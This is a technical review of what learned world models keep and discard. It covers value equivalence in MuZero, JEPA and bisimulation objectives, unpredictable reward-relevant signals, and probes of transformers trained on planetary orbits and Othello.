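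Adding functions to the set leaves fewer acceptable models. Let a model give A, B and C the probabilities a, b and c, which add up to 1. Matching the 0, 2, 1 function requires 2b + c = 1, so a = b. A range of models satisfies this, from an even split between A and B to certainty of C. Matching the 1, 1, 0 function as well requires a + b = 1, so c = 0 and only the true model is left.

The same thing happens in any finite environment. A value update averages over next states, so a model that is correct for two functions is also correct for every weighted sum of them. With n states, n independent functions are therefore enough to cover all functions. To cover all policies, it is enough to include, for each action, the policy that always takes it. The only model that is correct for all these functions and policies is the true environment.

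Grimm and colleagues also bounded how fast the class of acceptable models shrinks as policies and functions are added. If the rewards are known, there are S states and A actions, and the sets contain m independent policies and k independent functions, then the class has at most S × (S × A − m × k) dimensions. For ten states and four actions, the bound is 10 × (40 − m × k). Each added function lowers it by 10 if there is one policy and by 40 if there are four. With four policies and ten functions, the bound is zero.

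The principle matters most when the learner cannot represent the true model. The usual way to train a model is maximum likelihood, which selects the model that gives the highest probability to what happened. Suppose outcomes A and B each happen half the time and have values of 0 and 2, while C never happens and has a value of 1. The learner can choose only between a model that predicts A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and a model that always predicts C. Maximum likelihood rules out the C model because it gives zero probability to everything that happens. But the C model predicts the correct average value of 1, while the other model predicts 0.2. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can miss an exactly value-equivalent model in this way.

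### Proper value equivalence

The collapse to a single model is a problem for a learner with limited memory, because the learner would have to model everything to pass every test. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) therefore narrows the requirement. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if, in every state, each policy has the same value in the model as in the real environment. This definition no longer requires choosing a separate set of functions.

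Many models can meet this requirement even when the set contains all policies. For example, a model could have the robot's late drop box give a reward of 1 immediately instead of 1/0.9 a step later. This would get the timing wrong but still give the right value for every policy. In an experiment with a grid world of four rooms, one such model often predicted diagonal moves, which the real environment does not allow, but its errors cancelled out.

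Planning with any of these models still gives an optimal policy. Let p be the model's best deterministic policy, meaning one that picks a single action in each state, and let q be any other deterministic policy. q's real value equals its value in the model, which is no higher than p's value in the model, which equals p's real value. So no deterministic policy is better than p, and since a finite MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy, p is optimal. The argument requires the set to include every deterministic policy. If the set leaves out the only optimal one, the model may undervalue it and the planner may never choose it.

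Grimm and colleagues also prove that a model can get an irrelevant feature, such as the background of an image, completely wrong if no policy in the set has a value that depends on it. The two results are harder to combine than they seem, because the set of all deterministic policies includes ones that react to wall colour, and a model in which the walls change colour at random would get some of their values wrong. The robot can safely use such a model only if it plans with policies that ignore colour.

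To connect the theory to MuZero, Grimm and colleagues analysed a simplified version of its loss, with squared errors and no policy term. Under an assumption about how value errors are spread over states, the squared error in proper value equivalence for the policy that produced the training data is at most a constant times this loss. A model with a low loss therefore gives nearly correct values for that policy. The planning guarantee requires correct values for all deterministic policies, and a world with only ten states and four actions has more than a million of them (4¹⁰). When the researchers stored some of MuZero's past policies and also trained the model on those policies' values, the median score over the 57 Atari games improved slightly.

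### What trained models learned

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, trained small MuZero agents on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The real state consists of the car's position and velocity. The hidden state had only four numbers, and the researchers projected it into three dimensions to look at it.

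The encoder had largely recovered the two-dimensional space of positions and velocities, although reward was the only training signal from the game. It had also stretched that space, placing states with similar positions and velocities far from each other when they are many moves apart. A person would also describe the car by its position and velocity, but this is an easy match, since both affect how soon the car gets out.

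The dynamics network gave less orderly results. The researchers encoded every observation from a successful run. Then they encoded only the first observation and used the dynamics network to predict the later hidden states from the same actions. Both paths represented the same events, but the predicted one repeatedly went through a different region of the hidden space. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know what the program is planning, because a linear probe trained on encoded observations might not work on the hidden states in the search.

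Despite the drift, the agents' predictions were still good enough to solve Mountain Car with a real observation only once every ten steps. Penalizing drift sped up learning on Mountain Car but did not help on Cart Pole, where the agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested value equivalence directly by comparing the discounted reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the real game gave. The 80 agents played Cart Pole, the spacecraft game Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. All three games had deterministic rules, the setting DeepMind designed MuZero for.

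For the agent's own policy, the model's errors were close to zero over short stretches but grew steadily with the number of steps, even within the length used in training. The researchers also tested all 256 possible sequences of eight actions in Cart Pole, and every sequence of four actions in the other games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. Models were also most accurate on the policy from their own stage of training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the same agent's later, better policies. A planner using such a model has trouble finding a better policy because the model predicts that policy's value poorly.

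He and colleagues next replaced the value network's estimates in the search with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend more on the model. They ran this search both with the policy prior and with equal prior probabilities for all actions, which they call free search.

| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
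| Steps predicted in training | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Longest look-ahead in the search test | 16 | 128 | 32 |
| Free search with the learned model | some success, far below the true model | failed | failed |
| Search with the policy prior, against the prior alone | better | better | no better |

The policy prior hides the model's errors by keeping the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, value errors along the searched paths were smaller with the prior than without it. So a high score does not show that MuZero's model is value equivalent for any policy other than its own, and even for its own policy the equivalence is only approximate.

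Averaging predicted values during the search also helps. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) found in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* that in Go, an average over 15 or more predicted values was more accurate than a single one, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled. Larger searches kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, but performance in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man fell when the search used thousands of simulations per move.

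Newer work supports the idea that a planner can do without accurate state prediction. In *VPFlow*, Hu and Xu (2026) trained simulated robots on recorded data to reach whatever goal they were given. For any state and later goal in the same recording, the correct value depends only on the number of steps between them, so the model can learn it directly. They compared this system with an otherwise identical one that learned to match the encoding of the next state. On a task called scene-play, the value-trained system succeeded 78.4% of the time and the state-trained one 28.0%, even though the value-trained system's errors in predicting the next hidden state were orders of magnitude larger.

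On another task, moving a cube, the success rates were 79.2% and 0%. This comparison is less fair to state prediction, because the encoder had collapsed to a hidden state that was trivial to predict, and the system had none of the usual safeguards against collapse.

Unrestricted search also hurt performance here. Over 30 datasets, the robots' average success rate was 28.0% without search, 10.0% with a standard search over all actions, and 52.1% when the search stayed close to the kinds of actions in the recordings.

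### Random outcomes

MuZero's dynamics network outputs a single next hidden state for each action. Other models sample the next state from a distribution, which seems better suited to an environment with randomness. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when a model samples in this way, MuZero's loss and closely related losses can favour a wrong model over a perfect one.

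If an action leads to state A, with value 0, or state B, with value 2, with equal chance, a perfect model also draws A or B with equal chance, but independently of the real outcome. The model's draw differs from the real outcome half the time, and the squared difference in value is then 4, so the average loss is 2. A model that always predicts a state D with value 1.5 is wrong, because the correct average is 1, but its average loss is (1.5² + 0.5²)/2 = 1.25. Training will select the wrong model if these are the only two available.

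The reason is that the average loss has three parts:

average loss = (error in the average value)² + variance of the model's values + variance of the real values

For the perfect model these are 0, 1 and 1, and for the D model they are 0.25, 0 and 1. The variance of the real values is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect which model has the lowest loss. The variance of the model's own values penalises a model for being uncertain, even when uncertainty is correct. Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by subtracting an estimate of this variance, which the learner can get by drawing at least two next states from the model for the same situation. In the example, the correction lowers the perfect model's loss to 1 and leaves the D model's at 1.25. They prove that the corrected loss is calibrated, meaning that every model that minimises it predicts the correct average value.

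The correction is not enough for the value estimates, which MuZero's loss also trains. Suppose the model is perfect but the learner does not yet know what A and B are worth. When the model draws A, the real run goes to A half the time and to B the other half. Training therefore pulls the estimate for A towards 0 half the time and towards 2 the other half. The same happens for B, so both estimates settle at 1. This part of the loss erases a distinction that matters for reward. Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected loss only for the model and training the values separately, with a standard method that compares each state with what actually followed it.

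In tests on 1,000 small random environments, the corrected loss reliably gave the most accurate values except where outcomes were almost certain. It also clearly helped a MuZero-style learner control a simulated humanoid, but made less difference with a simulated dog.

The original MuZero avoids the variance problem because its model is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues prove that a deterministic model can be enough to predict value one step ahead, even when outcomes are random. If value varies continuously over a connected space of hidden states, some hidden state has exactly the average value, as C did in the earlier example. But that hidden state may not correspond to any situation that can occur. If a move is equally likely to lead to a win or a loss, a model that only has to predict value can treat it as a certain draw, which most people would not do.

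### Which of the permitted models a network learns

Value equivalence is more useful for working out what a model can leave out than what it contains. The theory describes a class of acceptable models, and *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) notes that MuZero and similar algorithms do not address which member of the class they find. MuZero's loss covers so few policies that this class is very large. The Mountain Car agents could have arranged their hidden state in many other acceptable ways, including some that made position and velocity much harder to recognise.

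It is hard to tell what MuZero's hidden states contain. Guei and colleagues trained an extra network, a decoder, to redraw the game from them. Stones on a Go board came out accurately, but the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man were blurry and the ball in Breakout was often missing. Playing Breakout well requires tracking the ball, and the agent averaged 359 points, so it probably did represent the ball in some form. The decoder may have missed it because it takes up very few pixels. The redrawn images may also include visual detail that an ordinary MuZero would drop, because the decoder's loss helped train the hidden states.

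The difference between the model and a human player is clearer in Gomoku. MuZero rules out illegal moves only for the move it is about to make. Deeper in the search, it can place a stone on an occupied point or continue after the game has ended. In one search tree that Guei and colleagues decoded, White completed a row of five after Black had already won, and the predicted value still favoured Black. Predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of a game, but the decoded boards for these impossible positions were blurred. A human player would say that the game was over, but MuZero's model has no separate category for finished games and only has to keep predicting the same winner.

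## A signal the agent can see but neither predict nor control

MuZero learns from rewards, so its training favours whatever helps to predict them. Many newer systems learn first from recordings without rewards and receive a task later, so they need another criterion for what to keep. A common one is predictability, which is a problem when the reward depends on something the agent can see but not predict. For example, a lamp in the robot's corridor might turn red or green at random to show which of two doors is unlocked.

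### Predicting a representation instead of an image

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, has two parts. An encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a predictor estimates what the encoder will output for the next observation. The basic loss is

‖ predictor(encoder(current observation)) − encoder(next observation) ‖²

In many versions of JEPA, the predictor also receives the agent's action. JEPAs predict representations instead of pixels because a model that predicts pixels has to use capacity on texture and lighting, while a JEPA can discard what it cannot predict, according to *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026). In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that predicting representations held up better than predicting the input when observations were unpredictable.

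Because the encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target, it can lower the loss by leaving something out. Suppose one of the encoder's outputs is 0 when the lamp is red and 1 when it is green, and the lamp takes a random colour at every step. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so this output adds 0.25 to the loss at each step. If the encoder leaves out the lamp's colour, it avoids that loss.

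The loss alone also allows the encoder to collapse, as it did in *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) on images of a world with one dot. JEPA systems therefore need a safeguard, such as a second loss term that makes each number in the encoder's output vary across observations. That term doesn't specify which features should supply the variation. A clock's steadily turning hand can supply it without adding prediction error, while using the lamp would add error.

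Bisimulation gives the opposite result. Suppose the robot earns 1 when its action matches the lamp and 0 otherwise, and the next colour is random whatever it does. For either action, the rewards under red and green differ by 1, and the chances of each next colour are the same. The bisimulation metric therefore puts the two colours at distance 1 + γ × 0 = 1. All four rungs of the ladder keep the distinction, since the best action differs. Yet both colours have the same value, because a robot that sees the lamp can match it and earn 1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, that value is 10.

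### Control and relevance

Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, sort features by whether the agent can influence them and whether they affect the reward. In their example, a person opens a curtain to let in as much sunlight as possible:

| | Affects the reward | Does not affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | the curtain | a bird that the moving curtain scares away |
| Uncontrollable | the weather | a distant plane |

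They argue that the person needs to consider only the curtain, since opening it is best in any weather. Bisimulation would also keep the weather, because the weather changes the reward.

Under their argument, an agent can ignore an uncontrollable feature only if the feature doesn't influence the controllable ones and affects the reward only by adding a separate term. Wang and colleagues name traffic lights as an exception. The robot's lamp is another, because the reward depends on whether the action matches the lamp's colour. Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, go further and argue that a policy needs every feature that affects the reward, whether or not the agent controls it. For example, a driver must adapt to other vehicles and to the weather.

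### One bit in the corner of an image

Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested a signal in all four combinations of controllable or not and relevant to reward or not. The main environment produces 12-by-12-pixel greyscale images. A 3-by-3-pixel patch in one corner shows a single bit, and the rest shows a moving wave pattern that is fully predictable. When the bit is relevant, the agent earns a reward of 1 if its action matches the bit and 0 otherwise. When the bit is controllable, the agent's action toggles it. When the bit is not controllable, it keeps its value at each step with a probability the experimenter sets. This probability was 0.5 in the main experiments, which makes the bit a coin flip.

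Pendharkar gave the same encoder architecture six training objectives:

1. Reconstruction, which redraws the image.
2. Plain JEPA.
3. Action-conditioned JEPA, whose predictor also receives the action.
4. Controllability-based JEPA, which adds a component for working out which action the agent took.
5. Inverse dynamics, which likewise learns from the actions taken.
6. Reward-grounded JEPA, which also learns from reward labels.

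A supervised reference learned directly from the correct value of the bit. After training, a linear probe tried to read the bit from the encoder's 128 numbers. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50, and Pendharkar counted the bit as retained from 0.75 upwards. These are averages over three training runs:

| Objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, relevant |
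|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Action-conditioned JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Controllability-based JEPA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Reward-grounded JEPA | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Supervised reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the reward-grounded encoder kept the bit when it mattered and dropped it otherwise, in line with the theory of Ni and colleagues. Reconstruction kept the bit in every case. The 0.67 for the controllability-based objective comes from one run that reached 1.00 and two that stayed near chance.

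The table leaves out inverse dynamics because Pendharkar's full grid used different data for it. Inverse dynamics scored 0.52 on the uncontrollable, relevant bit when actions were random, as in the main comparison. In the full grid, the agent usually took the correct action, which reveals the bit, and inverse dynamics scored 1.00. An encoder trained this way can therefore learn about the lamp from the actions of an agent that already responds to it.

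In a second environment, a small grid world, plain JEPA again scored 0.51 and reward-grounded JEPA 1.00. Action-conditioned JEPA and inverse dynamics reached 0.61 and 0.60, but their scores varied widely between runs.

The results for the controllable bit show that unpredictability is not the only reason an encoder may leave a feature out. Pendharkar writes in the introduction that every objective keeps a bit that is both controllable and relevant, but plain and action-conditioned JEPA scored 0.51 on it. Plain JEPA's score makes sense, because random actions make the bit look random. But the action-conditioned predictor was given the action and could have predicted the toggled bit perfectly. Its encoder may have left the bit out because the background already supplied all the variation that training required.

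A test in a third environment shows that predictability does matter. Plain JEPA scored 1.00 when the bit stayed the same from step to step and 0.61 when it was random, although the bit determined the reward in both cases.

In the main environment, the encoders that dropped the bit still represented plenty of other variation, so they had not simply lost nearly everything. Pendharkar checked this by measuring the effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the representation varies. The calculation scales the strengths of these directions (the singular values) to add up to 1, then takes the exponential of their entropy. Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2, while a split of 0.9 and 0.1 gives about 1.4. Every encoder that dropped the bit in the main environment had an effective rank between 38 and 42. The check is less informative in the grid world,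 where the rank was only about 3. But reconstruction kept the bit there with a rank of 3.3, so the low rank probably reflects the simplicity of the images.

Increasing the size of the representation from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised plain JEPA's accuracy only from 0.51 to 0.56. Adding reward labels helped much more. Accuracy was 0.72 with labels on 1% of the training steps, 0.77 with labels on 2% (just above the retention threshold), and 1.00 with labels on 5%.

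Pendharkar calls the bisimulation distance of 1 between the bit's two values "on-policy", but that distance comes from comparing the values one action at a time. Under a random policy, both values have the same average reward, so the on-policy distance would be 0.

This is a small study by a single author, with three runs per result and images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. It shows that the failure can happen, but Pendharkar makes no claim about how often it happens in natural video or large pretrained models.

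### When a random signal survives

A real traffic light differs from Pendharkar's bit because other things in view respond to it. In *Predictive Closure*, Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) argue that a JEPA can keep an unpredictable light if its colour helps predict whether a cyclist will stop. They prove, under idealised assumptions about training, that the objective selects features as a set. Among the sets that exactly fill the representation's capacity, it favours the one whose current values give the most information about its own next values. Including a random light adds uncertainty about the light's next colour, but its current colour can offset this by reducing uncertainty about the cyclist.

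To test this, the researchers trained encoders on images that contained two photographs and a small light. At each step, one photograph changed, the other stayed the same, and the light took a new random colour. The researchers varied how often the current colour determined which photograph would change next, from never to always. The more often it did, the more accurately a probe could read the colour from the representation, even though the light itself remained impossible to predict.

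Pendharkar's bit gave no information about anything else in the image, so this theory also implies that a JEPA will drop it. On this account, the risk is limited to signals that give no information about the rest of the data. In the robot's case, keeping the lamp's colour would help the encoder's predictions if the recordings showed the doors opening or staying shut, but not if the robot never tried the doors.

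What a JEPA keeps can also depend on unrelated parts of the scene. In another experiment by Levy and colleagues, the images contained two pairs of photographs, and the representation was too small to hold both. Making one pair more predictable made the other harder to read from the representation, even though the other pair had not changed. By contrast, adding an unrelated feature that has no effect on the reward leaves the other distinctions in a bisimulation partition unchanged.

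### Bisimulation without the reward

A JEPA can also keep too much. An unchanging background is very easy to predict, so the encoder has every reason to represent it, and a planner that relies on the representation may fail when the background changes. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, address this in DINO-WM, a system that predicts the outputs of a pretrained image encoder. They add a second encoder that reduces each image patch from 384 numbers to 32, with a loss based on the bisimulation metric:

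( ‖w₁ − w₂‖ − γ × ‖predicted next w₁ − predicted next w₂‖ )²

Here w₁ and w₂ are the new representations of two moments. Toso and colleagues dropped the reward term from the formula so that the model would not depend on a particular task. In a diagnostic run on their maze task, the error in predicting reward soon fell almost to zero, and they concluded that the reward added little. But a maze is a poor test of whether reward adds much, because the agent's position responds predictably to its actions.

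Without a reward term, the exact metric merges all states, just as it does for a robot that has never found the desk. JEPA-Bisim keeps positions in the maze apart by requiring the representation to vary. Toso and colleagues eventually exempt the direction of greatest variation from this requirement, because in their pretrained encoders that direction mostly reflected background and layout. Images of the same position against different backgrounds still had clearly different representations before this change, and closer ones after it. So the method's ability to ignore backgrounds depends partly on a human judgement about where the pretrained encoder represents them.

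On the tasks tested, JEPA-Bisim coped better than DINO-WM with visual changes that were irrelevant to the task. In a maze, five variations with altered backgrounds or moving distractors cut DINO-WM's success rate by an average of 21.5%, while JEPA-Bisim's rose by 3.1%. On a block-pushing task with little training data, DINO-WM's success rate fell by an average of 47.6% and JEPA-Bisim's by 7.8%. JEPA-Bisim succeeded less often than DINO-WM on the unaltered version of that task, at 36% against 48%.

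All these distractors were irrelevant to the task. Toso and colleagues did not test a random signal that sets the reward, but nothing in their loss favours keeping one. Two images that differ only in the lamp's colour lead to the same distribution of next images, so the method would treat that difference like a change of wallpaper.

### Three criteria, three partitions

Selecting features by control does not solve the problem either. *CF-JEPA* (2026) splits its representation into a part that responds to the agent's actions and a part that does not, and uses only the first part for control. This removes background noise, but it would also remove the lamp. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) keeps features in four groups, according to whether the agent controls them and whether they are relevant, and uses reward prediction to identify the relevant ones. On a scale where random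 actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, this raised the average score from 0.175 to 0.199 on ten familiar tasks and from 0.246 to 0.307 on six altered versions of those tasks. In four new environments, neither the original model nor the revised one did meaningfully better than chance.

None of these studies had human participants. But people keep some distinctions that they can neither predict nor control. Drivers, for example, have to learn the difference between a red light and a green one. People also name many things that don't affect what they are doing, such as a bird or a plane outside the window.

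*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) shows that predictability and control can select different features from the same images. The images contained three dots, one of which stayed still while another moved with the agent's actions. The JEPA encoders captured only the stationary dot, while an encoder trained to infer the action captured the action-controlled dot and ignored the stationary one. An encoder trained to reconstruct the images captured both.

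The robot's lamp adds relevance as a third criterion. Suppose each image shows the lamp, a wall and the robot's headlight. The lamp's colour is random and sets the reward. The wall is red or blue and never changes during a run. The robot's actions switch the headlight on and off at random. We can take the eight combinations to be equally likely. If the representation can hold only one bit, an encoder trained to predict the reward will group the images by lamp colour, a JEPA that does not receive the action will group them by wall colour, and an encoder that has to infer the action will group them by whether the headlight is on. Each grouping splits the eight combinations into two sets of four, and knowing an image's set in one grouping gives no information about its set in either of the others.

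## Othello and planetary orbits as tests of next-step prediction

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers have trained smaller networks the same way on board-game moves and planetary positions, because they know the true state behind each of these sequences. Such a network might learn that state, or it might learn only enough of it to predict the next step.

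### Merging pasts by their futures

Suppose a machine prints bits in blocks of three. The first two bits are coin flips, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows where the blocks begin is always in one of five situations:

1. A new block is about to begin.
2. The first flip was 0.
3. The first flip was 1.
4. The two flips matched, so the next bit will be 0.
5. The two flips differed, so the next bit will be 1.

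In the first three situations, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An observer who only has to predict that bit can merge these three situations and keep three groups instead of five. But the merged situations give different probabilities for longer sequences. For example, the next two bits will both be 1 half the time if the first flip was 0, never if it was 1, and a quarter of the time at the start of a block.

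Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of physics, merges two pasts only if they give the same probabilities for all possible futures. The resulting groups are called causal states. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved that the causal states are the unique smallest partition of the past that predicts as well as possible.

Predictive states extend the idea to agents that act. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) defines a test as a sequence of actions and observations. A test's prediction is the probability of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions. These predictions can be arranged in a table with a row for every history and a column for every test. If every column is a weighted sum of the same k columns, the predictions for those k tests determine all the others, so they can serve as the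 agent's state. The bit machine has five hidden states, so it needs at most five tests. Some systems need only three tests even though no finite number of hidden states could generate their behaviour.

Causal states come from much the same repeated splitting as the bisimulation partition. The first groups contain pasts with the same prediction for the next observation, and a group splits if the same observation takes its members to different groups. For the bit machine, one round turns the three groups into five. Bisimulation starts from rewards instead, so the two methods can disagree. The colour of the random lamp in the robot's corridor doesn't help the robot predict what it will see later, so a predictive state leaves it out unless the reward counts as an observation.

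A learner trained only to predict the next token may still need the finer partition, because a difference that doesn't affect the next token may affect a later one, as Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. A recurrent network that forgets the first coin flip cannot predict the third bit. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can look back at every earlier token, so it could ignore the first flip for a step and retrieve it when needed. Next-token training therefore puts less pressure on a transformer than on a recurrent network to keep a complete state at each step.

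### Planetary orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each had up to ten planets, and the network had to predict their next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for.)

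Newton's mechanics describes the state of such a system by its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues designed an inductive bias probe to test whether the network had learned this state. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow many. The researchers create a small set of labels that depend only on the true state, fine-tune the network on them, and record its predictions for other inputs. They repeat this with many sets of labels to find which inputs the network treats alike.

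When the number of states is finite, the probe gives two scores:

- **Respecting state** measures how consistently two inputs with the same true state get the same prediction.
- **Distinguishing state** measures how consistently inputs with different true states get predictions that differ across the sets of labels.

On both scales, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are necessary because a network that gives every input the same prediction does perfectly on the first but fails the second. Orbits vary continuously, so Vafa and colleagues compared the similarities among the network's predictions with those among the predictions of an "oracle" that had the true state. The match was poor. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

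They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force between a planet and its sun, and used a program to search for formulas that described the network's predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The program found a different false law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and in another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The program recovered Newton's law all five times from the predictions of an oracle, which averaged the most similar states in its training data.

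The comparison with the oracle is not entirely fair. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit when its sun is far heavier, and the simulation left out the pull between planets. Two systems that differ only in a planet's mass therefore have nearly identical orbits, and predictive states merge them. Even a network that had learned the perfect predictive state could not work out the force from it, whereas the oracle received the mass directly. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force values from every test system in the training data, so the network only had to work out the distance. It still failed, and the missing mass is a weaker explanation for that failure.

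A later paper, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), traced part of the failure to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began with an unrelated random code for every bin. It never fully learned which bins were neighbours. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from its code had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds.

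Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, with noise added to the inputs so that the networks learned to tolerate small errors. What a linear probe could read from these networks depended on how far back they could look:

| Positions available | Force | Dimensions of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | R² ≈ 0.999 | R² ≈ 0.9 |
| 100 | R² ≈ 0.9 | R² ≈ 0.998 |

With two positions, a network can estimate the next one by repeating the last displacement and adding a correction proportional to the force. With a hundred, it can fit an ellipse and continue along it, much as Kepler did before Newton. The ellipse method gave more accurate long-range predictions.

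All the suns in this simulation had the same mass, so a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel, and vice versa. Kepler's and Newton's descriptions therefore distinguish the same situations using different variables. Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes, so their results do not show whether the two-position network would apply Newton's law to a new task.

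### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A legal move traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on 20 million games, recorded only as lists of moves. The networks' top prediction for the next move was legal at least 99.2% of the time.

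For the probe, they gave every board a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned each network on 100 examples, then repeated this with 100 sets of labels. The inputs came from openings of up to ten moves. An "untrained" network in this table started the fine-tuning with random weights:

| Network | Respecting state, untrained | Respecting state, trained | Distinguishing state, untrained | Distinguishing state, trained |
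|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (RNN) | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Learning to predict moves made every network worse at distinguishing boards. Four of the five became better at treating different move sequences that lead to the same board alike, but the transformer did not. The scores also depend on the number of labelled examples used for fine-tuning. As that number rose from 10 to 500, the trained transformer's score for treating such sequences alike fell from 0.862 to 0.578, while its score for distinguishing boards rose from 0.363 to 0.853. This makes it hard to say that the network has one fixed way of grouping move sequences.

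Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves. Suppose a row contains an empty square, two of your opponent's discs and then one of yours. You can play on the empty square, and you still could if the second of your opponent's discs were yours. A network that only has to predict legal moves along that row can therefore ignore that disc's colour. When they fine-tuned networks to reconstruct whole boards, the reconstructions often contained wrong discs but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real boards.

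They also split the score for distinguishing state according to whether two different boards had the same legal moves:

| Trained network | Same legal moves | Different legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (RNN) | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

Every network confused boards more often when their legal moves were the same. But a network that grouped boards strictly by legal moves would score 0 in the first column and 1 in the second, and none comes close. The second column is almost identical to the overall scores, so pairs with the same legal moves were rare. Most of the overall shortfall therefore comes from boards that the networks failed to separate even though their legal moves differed, which grouping by legal moves doesn't explain.

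The networks had still learned a good deal about the board. Vafa and colleagues trained them to identify which colour had more discs, and the transformer reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that had not first learned to predict moves. Learning to predict moves first helped all five architectures on this task and on two others about the position of the discs.

### Evidence of finer states

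Earlier results on what Othello networks learn were more favourable. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of legal moves and recovered the board from its activations with a nonlinear probe. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that a linear probe could recover the board from the same network, with up to 99.6% accuracy per square, if the squares were labelled "mine", "yours" and "empty".

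Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network used this information. They changed a disc's owner by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. The network was therefore using the board to choose moves, although probably not for every prediction, since late in the game it often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board.

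Shai and colleagues tested the theory of predictive states more directly, with artificial processes such as the bit machine. The input did not mark where the blocks began, so their transformers had to infer this from the bits. An ideal observer of the same bits holds a belief state, which assigns a probability to each of the machine's five hidden states. There are 36 possible belief states, and many give the same odds for the next bit.

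A linear map recovered these belief states from the transformer's activations. Distances between the recovered states matched distances between the true beliefs closely (R² = 0.95), and matched distances between next-bit odds much less well (R² = 0.31). The transformer had therefore kept distinctions that it did not need to predict the next bit. The map worked only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all the layers, because no single layer contained the complete belief state.

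Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, extended the work to sequences produced by agents that respond to one another. They proved that an observer can keep a separate belief about each agent without losing any information, provided the beliefs start out independent. In one experiment with five agents, separate beliefs take 40 numbers, compared with 59,048 for a joint belief. The transformers' activations matched the separate beliefs. In a two-agent process, linear probes recovered the beliefs about both agents with an R² of at least 0.992.

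These beliefs also affected the predictions. When Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence, the network's output moved about 98% of the way to what an ideal observer would predict. Such edits did not work well for some other processes.

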